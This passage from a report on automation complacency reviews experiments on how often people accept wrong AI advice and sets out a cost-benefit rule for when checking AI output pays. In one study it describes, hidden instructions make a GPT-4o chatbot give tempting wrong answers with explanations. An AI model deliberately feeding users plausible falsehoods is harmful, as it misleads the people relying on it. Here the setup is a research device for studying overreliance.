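Recruiters with the 75% AI also worked harder than those with no AI. Part of the difference in effort may therefore come from a mediocre AI prompting people to look more closely, in addition to any relaxing effect of a good one. The clearest sign of relaxation was that recruiters with the perfect AI spent less time than those without AI. They were right to, since its recommendations contained no errors.

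Recruiters with any of the AIs outperformed those without one, and those with the perfect AI did best, so the experiment does not show that employers should buy worse AI. The recommendations came from prediction algorithms, which give a verdict on each candidate, so the results may not carry over to AI that writes text. Harvard D3, a research institute, still cites the study as a working paper in a later summary.

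### The evidence for each condition

Dell'Acqua assigned accuracy levels at random, so his experiment supports the idea that high reliability causes lower effort. But he also told recruiters what the levels were, whereas people at work more often have to judge a tool by how it has done so far. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch found that experiencing a failure of the aid had a stronger effect than experiencing an aid that worked reliably. A short record may not change behaviour much, however. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, and this had no clear effect on how participants treated the next seven, perhaps because three suggestions from an unfamiliar AI are too few to establish a reputation.

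The evidence on the effect of making corrections harder also comes from random assignment, but from a single study in which each person checked only ten tables. Beck and colleagues note that the extra work might have a larger effect in a longer task, as people get tired.

The evidence linking favourable attitudes towards an aid to errors is correlational. In Skitka's simulator experiment, students who believed that the aid made them more accurate, or that it let them hand over responsibility for the gauges, made more errors of both kinds. They reported these beliefs after the session, so they may have relied on the aid because of them, or they may have been describing what they had already done.

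Low confidence in one's own judgement has the weakest support of the four conditions. Aviation Today suggests that a pilot who has not been following events closely may doubt himself before he doubts the computer. This would explain why someone might follow a warning that conflicts with the instruments, but neither founding study tested this explanation.

In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters with more experience were more likely to depart from the AI's advice. They did better than less experienced recruiters when they had the 75% accurate AI, but worse when they had the 85% accurate or perfect one. This is indirect evidence about confidence, because experienced recruiters may be more confident but also know more about the work, and Dell'Acqua did not assign either confidence or knowledge.

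People could accept wrong advice because they lack knowledge, whether or not they feel confident. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught 82% of the errors they could find by comparing the AI's suggestion with the table, such as two swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. Some may have deferred to the AI because they were unsure, while others may have misunderstood the rules and agreed with it. The experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it does not show how many would have made the same mistakes on their own.

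## When is checking less a reasonable choice?

The monitoring experiments measured how many failures people missed. In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency, and Moray made the case again in 2003. A person with several things to watch cannot watch them all at once. If one is a reliable automated system, the best plan is to check it rarely, and even someone who follows that plan perfectly will miss some of its failures.

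Suppose an operator's best plan is to look at a system once a minute, and each failure shows on the display for 15 seconds. The operator will see about one failure in four. A researcher who counted only detections would record a miss rate of 75%, even though looking more often would have taken time from tasks that needed it more. If each failure stayed on the display until somebody responded, the same operator, checking just as often, would catch every one within a minute. Moray and Inagaki objected to calling such behaviour complacent. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on accident investigation, quotes their view that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

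### Measuring people against a standard

The objection does not rule out complacency. If there is a best rate of looking, someone who looks less often than that is complacent, even if nothing fails. To show this, researchers need to record where people looked and calculate how often they should have looked, because they can't learn either from a count of missed failures.

The click records from Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch's life-support experiment make it possible to tell partial checks from complete ones, but knowing what a complete check involves is not enough to decide whether it is worth the time.

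In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson tried to calculate how often people should check. Their model scored each way of dividing attention in a multi-task flight simulation and identified the best one. When they applied it to data from earlier experiments, they found that participants with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently, which is consistent with complacency. But these participants' monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made it less efficient the longer nothing went wrong. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor performance.

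Their result depends on the costs they chose. In their model, the best way to divide attention did not change with the automation's reliability, which is hard to reconcile with Moray's point that a reliable system needs less checking. A model with different costs might classify the same participants differently, and researchers have not agreed on which standard to test people against.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, found that nearly all the studies of AI advice they reviewed measured whether people relied on an answer. Only six of the 18 studies they list examined whether people verified it. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, mention a measure by Guo and colleagues that uses statistical decision theory to show when people follow an AI even though their own judgement would have served them better.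 This measure provides a standard for choosing between two answers, but not for deciding how much time to spend finding out which is right.

### A rule for when to check

A simple calculation gives a standard for a single piece of AI output. Let *p* be the chance that the output contains an error, *d* the chance that a check finds the error, *L* the loss if nobody finds it, and *c* the verification cost. Someone who does not check loses *p* × *L* on average. Someone who checks spends *c*, and then suffers the loss only when there is an error and the check misses it, which costs *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* on average. Checking is the cheaper choice when

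*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

The left-hand side is the average loss that a check prevents. Both sides must be in the same unit, and minutes are convenient. *L* is then the time it would take to fix the error's consequences, or the time people would give up to avoid them.

Suppose an AI tool makes an error in 2% of its outputs, and a check takes three minutes and finds 80% of errors. An error in a routine summary wastes an hour of somebody's time, while an error in a contract clause does harm equivalent to losing 100 hours.

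| | Routine summary | Contract clause |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from an uncaught error (*L*) | 60 minutes | 6,000 minutes |
| Average loss that a check prevents (*p* × *d* × *L*) | 0.96 minutes | 96 minutes |
| Cost of the check (*c*) | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Average net result of checking | 2.04 minutes lost | 93 minutes gained |
| Error rate above which the check pays | 6.25% | 0.0625% |

It is reasonable for the user to check the clause but not the summary, even though the tool is equally accurate on both. With these figures, checking is worth the time when an error would lose the user more than about three hours.

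Over 1,000 routine summaries, a user who follows the rule and skips the check lets all 20 errors through. An auditor who found them might call the user negligent, even though checking every summary would have taken 50 hours and saved 16. Moray's objection applies to office work too, since uncaught errors alone do not show that anyone should have checked more.

By the same arithmetic, a more thorough check is not always worth the extra time. Suppose the user could find 95% of errors in the contract clause by spending 30 minutes on it, instead of 80% by spending 3. The longer check would prevent 114 minutes of loss on average, for a net gain of 84 minutes, compared with 93 for the quick check. If an error caused ten times the loss, the thorough check would be better.

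Faster checks can also make routine work worth checking. If a tool linked each sentence of a summary to the matching moment in the recording, and this cut the check to 30 seconds, the check would take less time than the 0.96 minutes it saves.

Dell'Acqua's model of recruiters is a special case of this rule, with *d* and *L* both equal to 1. The rule leaves out the harm that checking can do. If a reader sometimes replaces true statements with false ones, that damage reduces the gain from checking.

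*L* should include losses to other people. The social worker spends the three minutes checking, but the client suffers if the case file records suicidal thoughts that the client never had. A person who counts only their own losses from an error will check less than the rule requires.

#### When some routine items are not routine

Users seldom know exactly how much time an error in each item would waste. If an error in a few of a pile of apparently routine summaries would waste 6,000 minutes, the average benefit of a check rises quickly. When a share *q* of the items carries this larger loss, a check prevents an average loss of 96*q* + 0.96(1 − *q*) minutes, which exceeds the three minutes it takes if *q* is more than about 2.1%. Above that share, checking every item is worthwhile if the user cannot tell which ones carry the larger loss.

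Below that share, checking everything takes more time than it saves, but checking nothing leaves the dangerous items unread. If 1% of the items carry the larger loss, a perfect way of picking them out would save 0.93 minutes (about 56 seconds) per item compared with checking nothing, so it would be worth using if it took less time than that. Picking them out that quickly may be feasible when a title or a client's history shows what is at stake. It is harder when the danger is in the text itself, since nobody could tell without reading it that a summary of an ordinary visit contained an invented reference to suicide.

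### Learning the error rate

The worked example assumed that the user knew the error rate, but real users have to estimate it, often from their own checks. For the routine summary, they need to know only whether the rate is above 6.25%, the point at which the three-minute check becomes worth doing.

If the tool erred 6.25% of the time, each check would find an error with probability 0.0625 × 0.8 = 0.05 and find nothing with probability 0.95. If errors fall independently, the chance of *n* checks in a row finding nothing is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at the 59th check. A user who has made 59 checks without finding an error can therefore rule out an error rate of 6.25% or more with 95% confidence.

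Even a tool that is good enough may fail this test. If its true error rate is 2%, there is only a 30% chance that 59 checks will find no errors, so most users would find at least one. Someone who decided in advance to allow one error would need 93 checks.

The 59 checks take about three hours. If the error rate is 2%, the user would have saved about two of those hours by never checking. But if the rate is 15%, each check saves a net average of 4.2 minutes, and a user who left 1,000 summaries unchecked would lose about 70 hours. Besides catching errors, the early checks therefore help the user decide what to do with later summaries. This added benefit is largest when the tool is new and much work remains.

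Personal experience almost never justifies skipping the check on the contract clause. Checking is worthwhile at any error rate above 0.0625%, and ruling out a higher rate with the same confidence takes nearly 6,000 checks without an error, or about 300 hours of work. A lawyer who has checked 200 clauses and found no errors has evidence that the tool is fairly good, but not enough to justify stopping.

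A clean run can also come from checks that miss most errors. Suppose someone skims a routine summary for three minutes and catches only 20% of errors. Skimming is then worthwhile only if the error rate is above 25%. At that rate it would find an error 5% of the time, so 59 clean checks would show that skimming is not worth the time. They would not show that the tool is accurate, because its error rate could still be nearly 25%. A long clean run from careless reading is therefore a reason to look for a better check before giving up on checking.

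Someone who stops checking an AI tool's output has little way to tell if the tool gets worse. They may still hear about errors from a client or a colleague, but only about those that cause noticeable trouble, and perhaps months later. Checking an occasional item would give them some evidence of how accurate the tool still is.

Past checks also become less useful when the tool or the work changes. If a supplier replaces the model behind a tool, the 59 clean checks were of a model the user no longer has. The new model may be better on average but may make different mistakes, and a user who skims for the old ones may miss them. Similarly, checks on short visits with people speaking clearly in a quiet room give little guidance on how the tool handles a family arguing in two languages.

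People outside office work also put too much trust in a run of good outcomes. Aerossurance recounts a 2015 near miss on the railway at Bessacarr, England. A team had walked back from their work site without incident while trains were running, so they assumed it would be safe to do it again after lunch. One safe walk is almost no evidence against a danger that appears once in a hundred walks.

### Do people weigh costs and benefits?

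The rule describes what people should do. If they follow something like it, we would expect them to accept fewer wrong answers when checking becomes easier or a right answer becomes more valuable. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested these predictions in five online studies with 731 participants in the United States.

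Participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and, in most of the studies, was right 80% of the time. The researchers chose this rate because people in pilot studies got 83.5% of mazes right on their own, so neither the person nor the AI had a large advantage. Participants got feedback during practice but not in the main part of the study, and nobody told them how accurate the AI was.

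The first study used easy mazes of 10 by 10 squares, medium mazes of 25 by 25 and hard mazes of 50 by 50. Participants who saw only the AI's suggestion accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in easy ones. Others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall, so these participants could check the answer by following the line instead of solving the maze. The highlighting reduced overreliance in hard mazes but made no clear difference in easy or medium ones.

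The cost-benefit account explains the results for easy and hard mazes. Following a line saves little effort in a maze that takes moments to solve, but a great deal in an enormous one. The researchers also predicted a benefit in medium mazes but did not find one. They suggest that these mazes were too easy for the saving to matter, which is plausible, but they proposed this explanation only after seeing the results.

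In the second study, some participants received the route as a list of written steps, such as left, up and right. Matching each step to the maze took more effort than following a highlighted line. These participants accepted more wrong answers than those with the highlighted route in both medium and hard mazes, and did no better than those with no explanation. An explanation therefore reduced overreliance only when it made the answer easier to check. Blanchard and colleagues draw a similar distinction for AI-written answers, arguing that source citations make an answer easier to verify, while explanations may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

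The third study made errors as obvious as possible by turning the highlighted route blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 participants who saw this version accepted none of the wrong answers. The group was very small and the study was exploratory, but the result suggests that people will reject an answer they can plainly see is wrong, even with no bonus for accuracy.

#### Paying for right answers

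The fourth study varied the reward for correct answers. Each of 114 participants worked on hard mazes, earning 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was higher. The highlighted route helped here too.

The checking rule gives very different results for the two halves of this study. The AI was wrong in 4 of the 16 main mazes (25%). If a check led to the right answer in 80% of those cases, checking would earn an average of 10 cents per maze at the high bonus and 0.2 cents at the low one. At the studies' usual pay of $4 for 20 minutes, 10 cents is worth 30 seconds and 0.2 cents just over half a second. On money alone, participants had almost no reason to check for the low bonus and reason to make only a fairly quick check for the high one, so accepting some wrong answers may have been sensible in both halves.

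In the last study, the researchers measured how much participants valued the explanations. Participants could do a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits, or with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower reward after each choice to estimate how many credits a participant would give up for the explanation. Participants gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones. In medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits (roughly two cents) for a highlighted route than for a written one. People were therefore willing to pay more for the explanations that saved them more effort.

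#### What the maze studies can establish

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe overreliance as a strategic choice. Their results support this to the extent that people checked more when checking took less effort or earned a larger reward, but they do not show that people checked the right amount. A participant who always checked half as much as the rule required could produce the same pattern, as long as they checked more when the bonus rose.

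In the studies of difficulty, some participants may also have tried to check the AI's answer and missed the mistake, rather than deciding that checking was not worth the effort. A bigger maze takes longer to check and is easier to get lost in, so making the maze bigger probably raised *c* and lowered *d*. The researchers recorded which answers people accepted, but acceptance alone does not show whether someone skipped the check or missed the mistake.

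The bonus study avoids this problem because paying more does not make a maze easier. It is therefore the best evidence that participants were making a choice. But each participant experienced both bonuses, so the contrast may have made the higher one more noticeable than steady high pay would be. Losing a 50-cent bonus is also much less serious than harming a client, and Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to high-stakes work. Other researchers have also paid people for accuracy, with less consistent results.

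### When reliance becomes complacency

Reliance becomes complacency when a person checks less than they should, given how often the output is wrong, how much harm a missed error would do, and how much time and effort checking takes. It also becomes complacency when they no longer have grounds for their estimate of the error rate.

Suppose a social worker carefully checks 59 summaries of routine visits, finds no errors, and then stops reading them. Relying on the summaries is reasonable if an error would waste about an hour and conditions stay the same. If the supplier then changes the model and she still doesn't check, she has become complacent, because her evidence is about the old model. She would be complacent even if the new model turned out to be more accurate, because only luck would have made skipping the checks harmless.

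The colleague who filed a summary unread after twenty good-looking ones had weaker grounds for skipping the check. Twenty summaries are too few to rule out an error rate that would make checking worthwhile, and it isn't clear that anyone had read them closely. Some errors in a social care file would also do far more harm than the loss of an hour. He was probably complacent about both how likely errors were and how serious they could be.

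Users can avoid complacency without testing every tool themselves, which few have time to do, because the evidence for estimating a tool's reliability can come from others. An employer could test the tool on typical cases, publish the results for each version and say which kinds of work the test covered. Those results would give users better grounds for an estimate than a vague memory of a hundred successes.

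The criterion also leaves open who is to blame, which answers part of Moray and Inagaki's complaint. When someone checks too little because they missed most errors, the fault may lie with a tool whose errors are nearly invisible, or with an employer who never told them about errors found later.

People can also check too little for different reasons. Aerossurance describes a proposal by Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety specialist, that investigators stop using the word "complacency" and instead ask how people perceived a risk and how much of it they would accept. A social worker who thinks the tool makes one error in 1,000 summaries, when it makes one in 20, needs better information. More information about the tool would not help if the social worker knows the true rate but accepts the risk because only the client would suffer. In that case, the social worker undervalues the client's loss.

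A third social worker might know both the error rate and the harm an error could do, and still have no time to check. A three-minute check takes time from her other work. If it would make her late to see a child in danger, she may be right to leave the summary unread. The council could give her time to check by allowing ten more minutes between visits.

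## Do higher stakes make people check more?

A check is worth more when an uncaught error would do more harm, so people who weigh the effort of checking against its benefit should check more as the stakes rise. Vasconcelos and colleagues saw something like this when they raised the bonus for solving a maze correctly. Researchers have also raised the stakes by charging people for wrong answers, telling them that they would have to justify their decisions, or putting them in simulated danger. Most of these experiments counted how often people accepted a wrong answer, and few measured checking directly.

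### Paying for right answers and charging for wrong ones

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People seldom write about such details online, so a language model is likely to invent an answer. The model in these experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all the questions wrong.

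Participants could always decline to answer. Declining is the careful response to a claim one cannot check, though it is not the same as checking. A social worker does something similar when she deletes a sentence from a summary because she cannot confirm it.

The first two of the five experiments offered no reward for accuracy. In the first, with 314 people, participants without an AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 6%. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the second experiment, with 310 people, replaced its live responses with wrong answers it had given earlier. The rates were 44% without the AI and 3% with it.

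The other three experiments added stakes. Half of the participants gained $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and got nothing if they declined to answer. The researchers assigned both the stakes and access to the AI at random. In the third experiment, with 812 people, they explained the payments once and asked participants to rate their confidence after every answer. In the fourth, with 843, they repeated the payment rule at every question and dropped the confidence ratings. In the fifth, with 853, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

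| | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions declined, third experiment | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Questions declined, fourth experiment | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Questions declined, fifth experiment | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Right answers, third experiment | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Right answers, fourth experiment | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
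| Right answers, fifth experiment | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |
| AI requests out of six, third experiment | – | – | 5.44 | 4.93 |
| AI requests out of six, fourth experiment | – | – | 5.27 | 4.53 |
| Average confidence out of 100, third experiment | 29.6 | 37.7 | 75.9 | 73.5 |

With money at stake, participants asked the AI for help less often and got more answers right. Accuracy also rose in the fifth experiment, where every participant saw the AI's answer, so asking less often cannot fully explain the improvement. Some participants must have rejected AI answers they would otherwise have accepted.

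Even so, among participants with stakes, those who had the AI got only about half as many answers right as those who didn't. In the fourth and fifth experiments, stakes closed roughly a third of the accuracy gap between people with and without the AI. In the third experiment, where participants read the payment rule only once, the gap shrank from 18 points to 16.

Participants who had the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so besides filling gaps in their knowledge, it must have led some of them to give up a correct answer they knew or could have worked out.

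#### The interaction that did not appear

The researchers had predicted that higher stakes would make people decline questions more often, but that this effect would be weaker when an AI was available. None of the three experiments found reliable evidence that the AI weakened the effect. In Experiment 4, higher stakes raised the share of questions declined by 9 percentage points without the AI and by 6 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Experiment 5, the increase was slightly larger with the AI than without it.

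This does not prove that stakes work equally well with and without an AI. A rise from 2% to 8% is fourfold, while a rise from 32% to 41% is just over a quarter, so the comparison depends on whether we use percentage points or proportions. The effect of stakes on declining also varied between experiments. It was too small to distinguish from chance in the third, clear for both groups in the fourth, and clear only for the group with the AI in the fifth. The reminders may explain the difference, but the researchers dropped the confidence ratings at the same time, and giving those ratings might have encouraged people to guess.

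#### Confident and losing money

Under this payment rule, answering makes sense only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. If the accuracy figures are shares of all six questions, as they appear to be, participants with the AI and the stakes lost an average of 36 to 39 cents in total, close to the £0.30 fee for taking part. They would have done better by declining every question. Participants with the stakes but no AI lost only about 3 to 8 cents.

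Declining took no more effort than answering, so confidence explains these losses better than reluctance to make an effort does. Participants with both the AI and the stakes rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average. If that meant they believed, wrongly, that they had roughly a 70% chance of being right, answering was the sensible choice, and doubling the payments would have given them no reason to change it. However, averages can hide a lot of variation between questions, and only the third experiment measured confidence.

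Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants' reliance on the advice cannot count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. The AI was unreliable on these questions, but participants did not know that the researchers had chosen them to make it fail. Someone who has found chatbots reliable on other subjects has at least some reason to accept an answer about a film. Whether that person is complacent depends on how good the reason is, which the experiments did not measure.

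The results are also weak evidence of how often AI is wrong. When the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all three got Monica's vehicle wrong but were often right about the other films. Nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

### Advice that is right half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) varied whether the AI was right, which lets us see whether people can tell good advice from bad. Their three experiments, with a total of 1,372 people, used seven short reasoning problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

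Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 359 people worked on problems in a laboratory, about a third of them without the chatbot. People with the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the problems, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. People with it solved 71.0% when its answer was correct and 31.5% when its answer was wrong, including problems on which they did not consult it. They were also more confident (77% compared with 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

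#### A 30-second limit

High-stakes decisions often have to be made quickly. The second experiment did not vary the stakes, but it limited some of its 485 participants to 30 seconds per problem. Participants with the limit followed 72.3% of the wrong answers they received, and those without it followed 74.6%. For correct answers, the figures were 67.4% and 80.3%. There was no reliable evidence that the limit changed how well people told correct advice from wrong advice.

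The time limit did reduce accuracy, by about 13 points on problems where the chatbot was available and 14 points on a problem where it was not. It also made rejecting the chatbot's answer less useful. Across Shaw and Nave's combined experiments, participants under the time limit rejected the chatbot's wrong answer and found the right one in only 6.2% of cases, and rejected it but still got the problem wrong in 13.8%. Some of those failures may be from participants who ran out of time, because the researchers scored unfinished problems as wrong.

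A person in a hurry may distrust the AI's answer but have no time to find a better one. An employer who saw only the override rate would miss this distrust.

#### Payment and feedback together

The third experiment raised the stakes for 238 of its 450 participants. They earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they were right. The others got neither the payments nor the feedback.

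| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI answers rejected, when consulted | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct AI answers followed, when consulted | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Problems solved when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Problems solved when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Problems solved without the AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Participants who received payment and feedback rejected more than twice as many wrong answers and slightly fewer correct ones, so they had become more selective, not just more suspicious. They still followed nearly 58% of the wrong answers.

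The experiment cannot show how much of the change came from the money. Feedback alone could have produced the change, because it showed participants that the chatbot made mistakes. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, so a participant who consulted it on three problems had about a seven in eight chance of receiving at least one wrong answer. If she followed that answer, she learned immediately that it was wrong, and could become more careful even if the 20 cents didn't matter to her. Feedback could also have taught participants that the obvious answer to these problems tends to be wrong, which would help them with or without a chatbot.

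Separating the effects of payment and feedback would have required two more groups, one with payment only and one with feedback only. The film experiments tested payment without feedback, and accuracy with the AI rose by 5 to 7 points, compared with about 15 here when the AI was wrong. This hints that feedback plays a large role, but the payments and tasks also differed. The film experiments asked about details such as the colour of a uniform, which people can't work out by reasoning as they can the price of a ball.

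Part of the improvement also had little to do with how people treated the chatbot. Accuracy rose by 22 points on the problem without AI, more than it rose on problems where the AI was wrong. Participants' results still depended on the chatbot's accuracy almost as much as before. The difference in their accuracy between problems the AI got right and those it got wrong fell only from 38 points to 36.

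### Having to justify a decision

The payments in these experiments went to the person making the decision, but in social work or medicine, most of the loss from an error falls on a client or patient. Accountability, which means having to explain one's decisions to someone else, makes the person who could have checked bear part of that loss.

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants in a flight simulation made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Being accountable for how quickly they responded or how well they tracked a target did not reduce these errors.

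The difference makes sense if the problem is where people direct their attention. Someone who expects questions about her tracking has a reason to watch the target more closely, which leaves less attention for the gauges that would reveal the automation's mistakes. Similarly, a council that reviews how many visits its social workers complete may make them work harder without making them read their summaries, and could even make them read less.

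Results from professional pilots were less encouraging. In the simulator study with the false engine fire, Mosier and colleagues also tried to make some of the pilots feel more accountable, but this had no significant effect on their performance. The researchers found a difference only when they grouped the pilots by how accountable the pilots said they felt.

*Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, an earlier report on students and commercial pilots, also reports that participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check that it was working correctly and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports less bias among people who felt accountable. These reports come from one group of researchers and may describe some of the same participants, so they are weaker evidence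 than a similar number of independent studies.

Feeling accountable is also different from being held accountable by an experimenter. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more instruments, in which case holding other pilots accountable would not necessarily make them check more. Or professional pilots may already feel responsible for their aircraft every working day, so an experimenter can add little, while students, who have no such habit, respond more. If so, the results from students may exaggerate the effect of adding accountability in a profession that already has plenty of it.

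Wilkins's thesis on accountability and automation cites Shah and Bliss's 2017 experiment, along with that of Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, as evidence that accountability improves performance. Shah and Bliss had 52 students search for targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The aid in Skitka's first simulator experiment was right 94% of the time, so Shah and Bliss's students had more reason to doubt theirs.

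People who are accountable for their decisions may still cooperate with an AI. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) reports an experiment with 40 people in which those who expected to justify their strategy took more time and shared more resources with an AI partner. The extra time suggests that they thought more about their decisions. They may have shared more because they concluded that cooperating would be easier to defend.

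Accountability may also make people rely too little on an algorithm. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla argue in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people analyse information more critically when they are more accountable, which draws their attention to an adviser's imperfections. Other research suggests that people punish algorithms more harshly than humans for mistakes. An accountable person might therefore reject a good algorithm because of a small error rate that she would forgive in a colleague. A manager who counted only accepted errors would mistake this underreliance for an improvement.

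### Danger in a simulator

Experiments that raise the stakes with money or accountability leave out physical danger, which makes errors serious in a cockpit or an operating theatre. Experimenters cannot put participants in real danger, so they simulate it or ask participants to imagine it.

In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017) propose that trust influences whether people depend on a warning system only if they have a real choice and run some risk by depending on it. If nothing can go wrong, a person may go along with a system she distrusts. On this view, we can infer little from an experiment without stakes about how much the same people would rely on a system that could hurt them.

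Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn (2016, *In Automation We Trust?*) had participants choose the safest route for a simulated military convoy when an automated tool and a human adviser disagreed. Participants trusted the human adviser more as they perceived more risk, and they trusted the tool less as their workload rose. But someone who relies more on a colleague when the danger grows has not necessarily checked either source, and the colleague may also have got the answer from a machine.

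Danger can also change which kind of error people prefer to make. Students in Skitka's car scenario leaned towards acting when it was safe to stop. If missing a real fault would be far worse than responding to a false one, higher stakes may make people quicker to obey an alarm. This can be a sound choice, but it produces more commission errors when the alarm is wrong. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine may have been reacting to the stakes as well as to the automation. If so, raising the stakes would have made that error more likely, even if it also made them better at noticing problems the automation had missed.

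### From ten cents to a patient's life

People might accept far fewer wrong answers if a mistake could kill a patient or end their career instead of costing them ten cents. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that their payments were modest and that larger ones, or a threat to someone's reputation, might have a greater effect.

In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* (2023), Enke and colleagues tested much larger payments, though without an AI. They offered students in Nairobi far more than laboratories normally pay. The tasks included reasoning problems like those Shaw and Nave used. The students spent longer on the tasks when the payments were very high, but performed only slightly better, if at all.

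Shaw and Nave's payments were small, yet people who received payment and feedback did 22 points better on the problem without AI. If very large payments alone barely improve performance on such problems, feedback probably accounts for much of that gain. The studies had different participants and procedures, so this is only an indication. It matters because employers can raise the stakes by threatening penalties, but it is much harder to tell people promptly which of the outputs they accepted were wrong.

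#### When effort does not find the error

Large payments can make people work longer without making them more accurate, because effort helps only if they can recognise a mistake. In the checking rule from the previous section, higher stakes raise *L*, the loss from an uncaught error, but not *d*, the chance that a check finds the error.

In the earlier contract clause example, a three-minute check is worthwhile if it finds more than 2.5% of errors, so even a very poor reader should check. But the benefit depends heavily on how good the reader is.

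| | Finds 80% of errors | Finds 20% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss without a check | 120 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Average loss that the check prevents | 96 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Average loss that remains | 24 minutes | 96 minutes |

Both readers respond correctly to the stakes by checking every clause. The weaker reader still misses four out of five errors, and raising the stakes further would increase the loss from those errors without improving the reader's ability to find them. Participants in Beck and colleagues' emissions task had a similar problem when they needed to know the rules to spot an error.

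Shaw and Nave found some evidence that ability matters as well as effort. In their first experiment, participants who scored higher on a short test of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) were less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. In the second, test scores did not predict this. In both experiments, people who trusted AI more followed more wrong answers.

High stakes may still help people who cannot spot an error, by persuading them to decline to answer, ask an expert or use another source. In the film experiments, some people did this when wrong answers cost money. But they have to realise that they do not know, and AI answers made people more confident even when the answers were wrong. A doctor who has just read a fluent but mistaken answer about a dose may see no reason to look it up, however much she cares about the patient.

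#### Stakes that people have to notice

Small payments could also exaggerate the effect of stakes. In the fourth and fifth film experiments, participants saw the payment rule at every question, and each wrong answer had a definite cost. At work, the harm from an error is usually uncertain. It may come months later or affect somebody else, and no reminder of it appears on the screen. A nurse who checks prescriptions all day knows that a mistake could kill, but she may not be thinking about that by the two-hundredth prescription. Participants answered only six or seven questions, too few to show whether higher stakes keep people careful through a long run of good results.

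The experimenters also told participants what was at stake. At work, people have to judge this for themselves, and it is not clear how well they do it. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed studies for evidence that people scrutinise AI answers more closely when the subject is important or prone to error, but none of the studies compared more and less important content in the same experiment. Researchers who studied medical advice, for example, used only medical questions, so they could not tell whether the subject made people more careful.

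## How do people check AI output in everyday work?

Outside experiments, people decide for themselves which AI outputs to check. Researchers have studied these decisions by asking people what they do, planting errors in an AI's work and watching how programmers respond, and analysing records of how people use AI tools. Most of these records come from programming, where software logs nearly every step.

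### What people say about their checking

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each described three times they had used it. The researchers discarded vague and duplicate examples and kept 936. Participants said they had thought critically in 555 of these, or about 59%.

In this survey, critical thinking includes setting a goal, rewording a request and changing the tone of an answer as well as checking, so the 59% is not the share of outputs that people verified. Among the participants who described something closer to checking, 125 compared the output with clear criteria, such as whether a program ran, and 114 compared it with an outside source. A nurse, for example, checked a leaflet for diabetic patients against her hospital's guidelines. Only 23 described looking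 up the sources that the AI had cited.

The researchers used a regression to see which features of the task and the person were associated with critical thinking. Participants rated three kinds of confidence from 1 to 5.

| Confidence in | Coefficient | Change in the odds of reporting critical thinking, per extra point |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's ability to do the task | −0.69 | Halved |
| One's own ability to do it without AI | 0.26 | Up 30% |
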